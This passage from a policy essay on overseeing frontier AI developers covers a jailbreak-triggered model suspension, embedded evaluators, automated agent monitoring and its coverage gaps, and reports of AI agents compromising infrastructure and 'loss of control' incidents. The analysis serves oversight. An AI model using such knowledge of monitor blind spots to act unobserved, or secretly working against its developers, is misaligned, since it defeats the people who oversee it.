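On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Customers regained access on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, though the researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

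Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and a large amount of computing power. The settlement did not set a public standard for later developers.

Because of the order, Anthropic lost part of the most profitable period in a model's life. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 90 days, an 18-day suspension takes up a fifth of it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so it probably lost less than a fifth of the income from that period. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it, and a small company may not have had a replacement ready.

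### How developers may respond

Several responses to outside tests have been documented, but surprise tests of frontier models are too rare to show which response they would cause most often.

| Response | Example | Documented or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting compliance | Anthropic's new filter and its promises to the government | The changes are documented; how long they will last is not |
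| Preparing for likely tests | Meta's deletion of advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find | Documented for predictable checks; predicted for surprise tests |
| Delayed or limited release | OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request | Documented |
| Longer use inside the company | None linked to outside tests | Predicted |
| Withdrawal from voluntary schemes | Anthropic's refusal to give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 | One refusal is documented, but not as a response to surprise tests |

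A lasting fix may cover only one method. Anthropic's new filter targets the method in Amazon's report, and the 99% figure applies to that method. An auditor would need to try variations of the method to find out whether the filter handles the wider problem.

If surprise tests apply only to released models, developers are likely to use their models internally for longer before releasing them. A developer that delays release loses sales, but it can still use the model to speed up its own research. An authority can remove this incentive to delay by inspecting internal models as well.

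Sudden government action could lead developers to leave voluntary schemes or to join them. A company may stop sharing models if it fears that the results will lead to an order. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't participate voluntarily. A person familiar with the Fable 5 case made a similar prediction to Axios, calling the outcome a "de-facto licensing regime".

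Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a small flaw if the report could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic responded to the suspension by opening a programme for researchers to send it possible jailbreaks directly.

### Making surprise fair

Developers can reasonably object to losing a product over a test they couldn't prepare for. However, they can know what counts as a violation without knowing when someone will check or which questions they will ask, just as drivers know the speed limit without knowing where the police are.

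For jailbreaks, a public rule could build on the framework that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The framework scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so the framework would still need a rule for combining the scores. Because developers are helping to write a standard that governments may use to judge them, an independent body should set the final thresholds.

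The second protection is a right of reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with limits that stop them from influencing the conclusions. In the Fable 5 case, a day to reply would have let officials compare the model with its weaker rivals before deciding. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a reply, an authority could suspend the product immediately, with the order lapsing after a few days unless the authority gives the company its evidence. Staff with security clearance could review any classified evidence.

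An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and it has to be quick. The customer sued 11 days into an 18-day suspension. A small developer with one product might not survive a wait of several months, even if it won its appeal.

None of these protections would spoil the surprise, because they apply after the auditor has collected the answers. Even if a developer changed its filters while preparing a reply, the auditor would still have records of what the product did on the day of the test.

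## Can evaluators inside the company replace surprise?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The idea is that an evaluator who is there every day has no visits to announce. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff.

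Suppose a developer wants to relax its chatbot's chemistry filter because the filter blocks too many questions from students. An outside tester might notice weeks later that the chatbot's answers had changed, without knowing why. An embedded evaluator could read the proposal, ask the engineers what they had tested, and try the relaxed filter before any customer did.

In the hospital formula from the second section, a warning can add improvement that lasts only for the visit (*V*) and concealment (*C*). If an evaluator stays at the company permanently, *V* is as good as a lasting improvement. The company can still conceal problems, and daily contact with the same evaluator gives it time to learn what that person doesn't check.

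### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has based resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually two or more at each site. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation checks. Under a long-standing policy, inspectors stay at a plant for at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to its staff. The NRC pays the inspectors, so a company can't cut their pay over a bad report, even though the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

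The NRC still values surprise. Its rules forbid plant staff from telling colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. It also sends specialist teams from its regional offices, because two resident inspectors can't be experts in everything.

Resident inspectors can miss serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors based at the plant. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections had given it an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant's condition. The operator later admitted that its staff had made false statements to the NRC while arguing that the plant could safely keep running.

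### The commitments of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would assess the alignment of models, report incidents and check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give similar access.

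Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to name other evaluators within weeks and that Accenture will also work for other developers.

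Accenture already had close business ties with Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, the two had agreed in 2025 to bring Claude to other companies, with 30,000 people to be trained on it. Accenture also expected its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI partners to more than double within a year. A harsh report from Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt other parts of its business.

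On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's reward should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the letter later gained more than 200 signatures and that it also asks for full editorial control and for several groups of evaluators at each company.

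Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says the money should come from governments or a pooled fund in the long term. Anthropic was also discussing embedded work with METR, which would pay for the work itself. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks and other critics doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

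On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to independent outside auditors, but they still largely control what outsiders can see, investigate and publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The accord is voluntary, so an evaluator who is refused access cannot use it to force the company to cooperate.

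### What OpenAI's assessors may examine

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this arrangement. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices and were accompanied by staff on site. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

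In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, and Transluce explains its own terms in more detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; four months | OpenAI can request redactions and chooses which staff Apollo may talk to |
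| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

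These terms are in some respects more open than the summer pilot's. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is still part of OpenAI's governance.

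Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was central to Amodei's proposal. Three former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise and say the company could easily hide things under them. OpenAI says that it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase.

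A six-week pilot also can't replace surprise. OpenAI approved Transluce's staff in advance, agreed on what they would examine and knew they would arrive in early December. A company that wanted to hide a risky experiment from them could delay it until they had left. Such a pilot resembles a long scheduled audit with unusually good access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, but that would leave most of the year uncovered.

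### What presence can reveal

Embedded evaluators can examine training and internal use, which testers with customer accounts cannot reach. AI systems can behave very differently in internal use than in the product. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT set-up. If, for example, internal agents did this in one of every 100 difficult tasks and the product did it in one of every 10,000, a tester would need about 300 trials of the internal agents for a 95% chance of seeing it, but about 30,000 of the product.

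METR can sample from the checkpoints of OpenAI's largest training run, and Apollo can examine what the training rewarded. Neither evaluator could do this from outside the company, even using accounts that OpenAI couldn't trace to it.

Evaluators inside the company may also learn of incidents that never became public. California's attorney general claims in a lawsuit that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. An evaluator with access to the incident records could check the number and see how the company responded to each incident.

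The amount of material can overwhelm a small team, however. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as those in the attack. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for both access and their main research tool.

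### Capture, goodwill and blind spots

Evaluators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be lenient. METR's Rif Saurous told California's Senate that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says other evaluators have told her they are careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

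Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Like Anthropic, she favours a pooled fund, which was also part of the successful Gujarat experiment. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff can come to share their outlook even if someone else pays them. Rotation reduces this risk, but it replaces people just as they have learned how the company works.

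In a September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, also warns of capture, in which overseers begin to serve the companies they oversee. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports two of the paper's other concerns. One is "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The other is that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights. For example, an evaluator testing whether a company's model provides nerve agent recipes might not notice that it treats job applicants unfairly.

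Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, argues that outside testing can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. If an evaluator objects to a release and the company goes ahead anyway, the evaluator may be able to tell the board or the public, but neither has to act. A legal duty to accept evaluators would help, but it could lead companies to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT warns that this can make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

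Companies also limit access for reasons other than hiding problems, such as the worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. But an evaluator can't easily tell a restriction that protects a secret from one that hides a fault. Reading every file in the approved folders doesn't reveal what is in the others. Even if an employee mentions a problem, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

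### Proposals to make evaluators compulsory

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican), would place outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. OpenAI supports it. The bill had not become law by late November 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, requires auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to Mondaq, these auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. If a similar rule applied to Accenture, it would raise the question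 of whether the firm's other business with Anthropic impairs its objectivity.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to accept an audit. SB 813 gives developers an incentive to do so, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

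The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some of the deadlines forward on 18 September. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The order also asked officials and outside experts whether frontier developers should have to accept such an organisation on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

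The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, recommends giving evaluators far more power than OpenAI's pilots do. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says licensed organisations would assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The state would set the safety standards and could order an emergency shutdown. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose who examines them.

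None of this is law yet. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the plan but warns that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth. He adds that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect only in January 2028. California could act sooner with a two-thirds majority in both houses or a special session of the legislature. Until a law takes effect, developers decide how much evaluators inside their offices may see.

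### Continuous monitoring

Automated monitoring is another form of permanent presence. Software scans what AI agents do, such as the commands they run, and flags suspicious actions for a person or another model to review. It works at night and can cover far more than any evaluator, but it can check only the activity that is sent through it. METR and Redwood estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

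A second check is most useful when it doesn't rely on the first. Suppose a monitor covers 75% of the traffic and recognises 80% of the serious incidents in it. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored traffic, the monitor catches 60% of them overall. Suppose also that an embedded evaluator using other evidence, such as server records and interviews, would find half of all incidents. If the two miss incidents independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. But if the evaluator looks only into cases the monitor has flagged, the two together still miss 40%.

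| Check | What it can see | Whom it must trust | Which failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Training, internal use, staff and decisions, within the agreed access | The company, to grant access and keep honest records | Problems outside the agreed access, or that the evaluator has come to accept as normal |
| Automated monitoring | Actions on the monitored systems, at any hour | Whoever sets up, runs and reviews the monitor | Unmonitored activity, and harm that the software doesn't recognise |
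| Surprise test through ordinary accounts | The product that customers get that day | The tester, to choose fair questions and report all the results | Internal models, unsafe decisions not yet visible in the product, and rare failures |

### How the three can check one another

An embedded evaluator can make surprise tests more informative. An evaluator who sees a product update could tell outside testers when to repeat their questions. The two would need a private way to communicate, because a message sent from a company laptop could reveal the test. After the test, the evaluator could check the company's settings for special rules applied to the testers' accounts, like those Uber used against officials.

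Surprise tests can also check the evaluator. If the evaluator reports that the chemistry filter works and a covert tester gets a usable recipe the next day, the company may have shown the evaluator a different system, or the evaluator may not have been careful enough. The covert tester should therefore work for a separate organisation and not need the developer's permission to test again.

Evaluators can use monitoring records to choose what to examine, but they also need to pick some days at random and look at activity that the monitor didn't flag. Otherwise, the company may learn which records they never open. Random selection adds some surprise even when evaluators are always on site, because the company doesn't know which day's records it will have to explain.

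The right combination of inside evaluators and covert tests depends on how a company uses AI. A small business that sells a chatbot built on another developer's model has little for a full-time evaluator to watch, and occasional covert tests may be enough. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research needs evaluators inside, because there are no customer accounts for testing that model.
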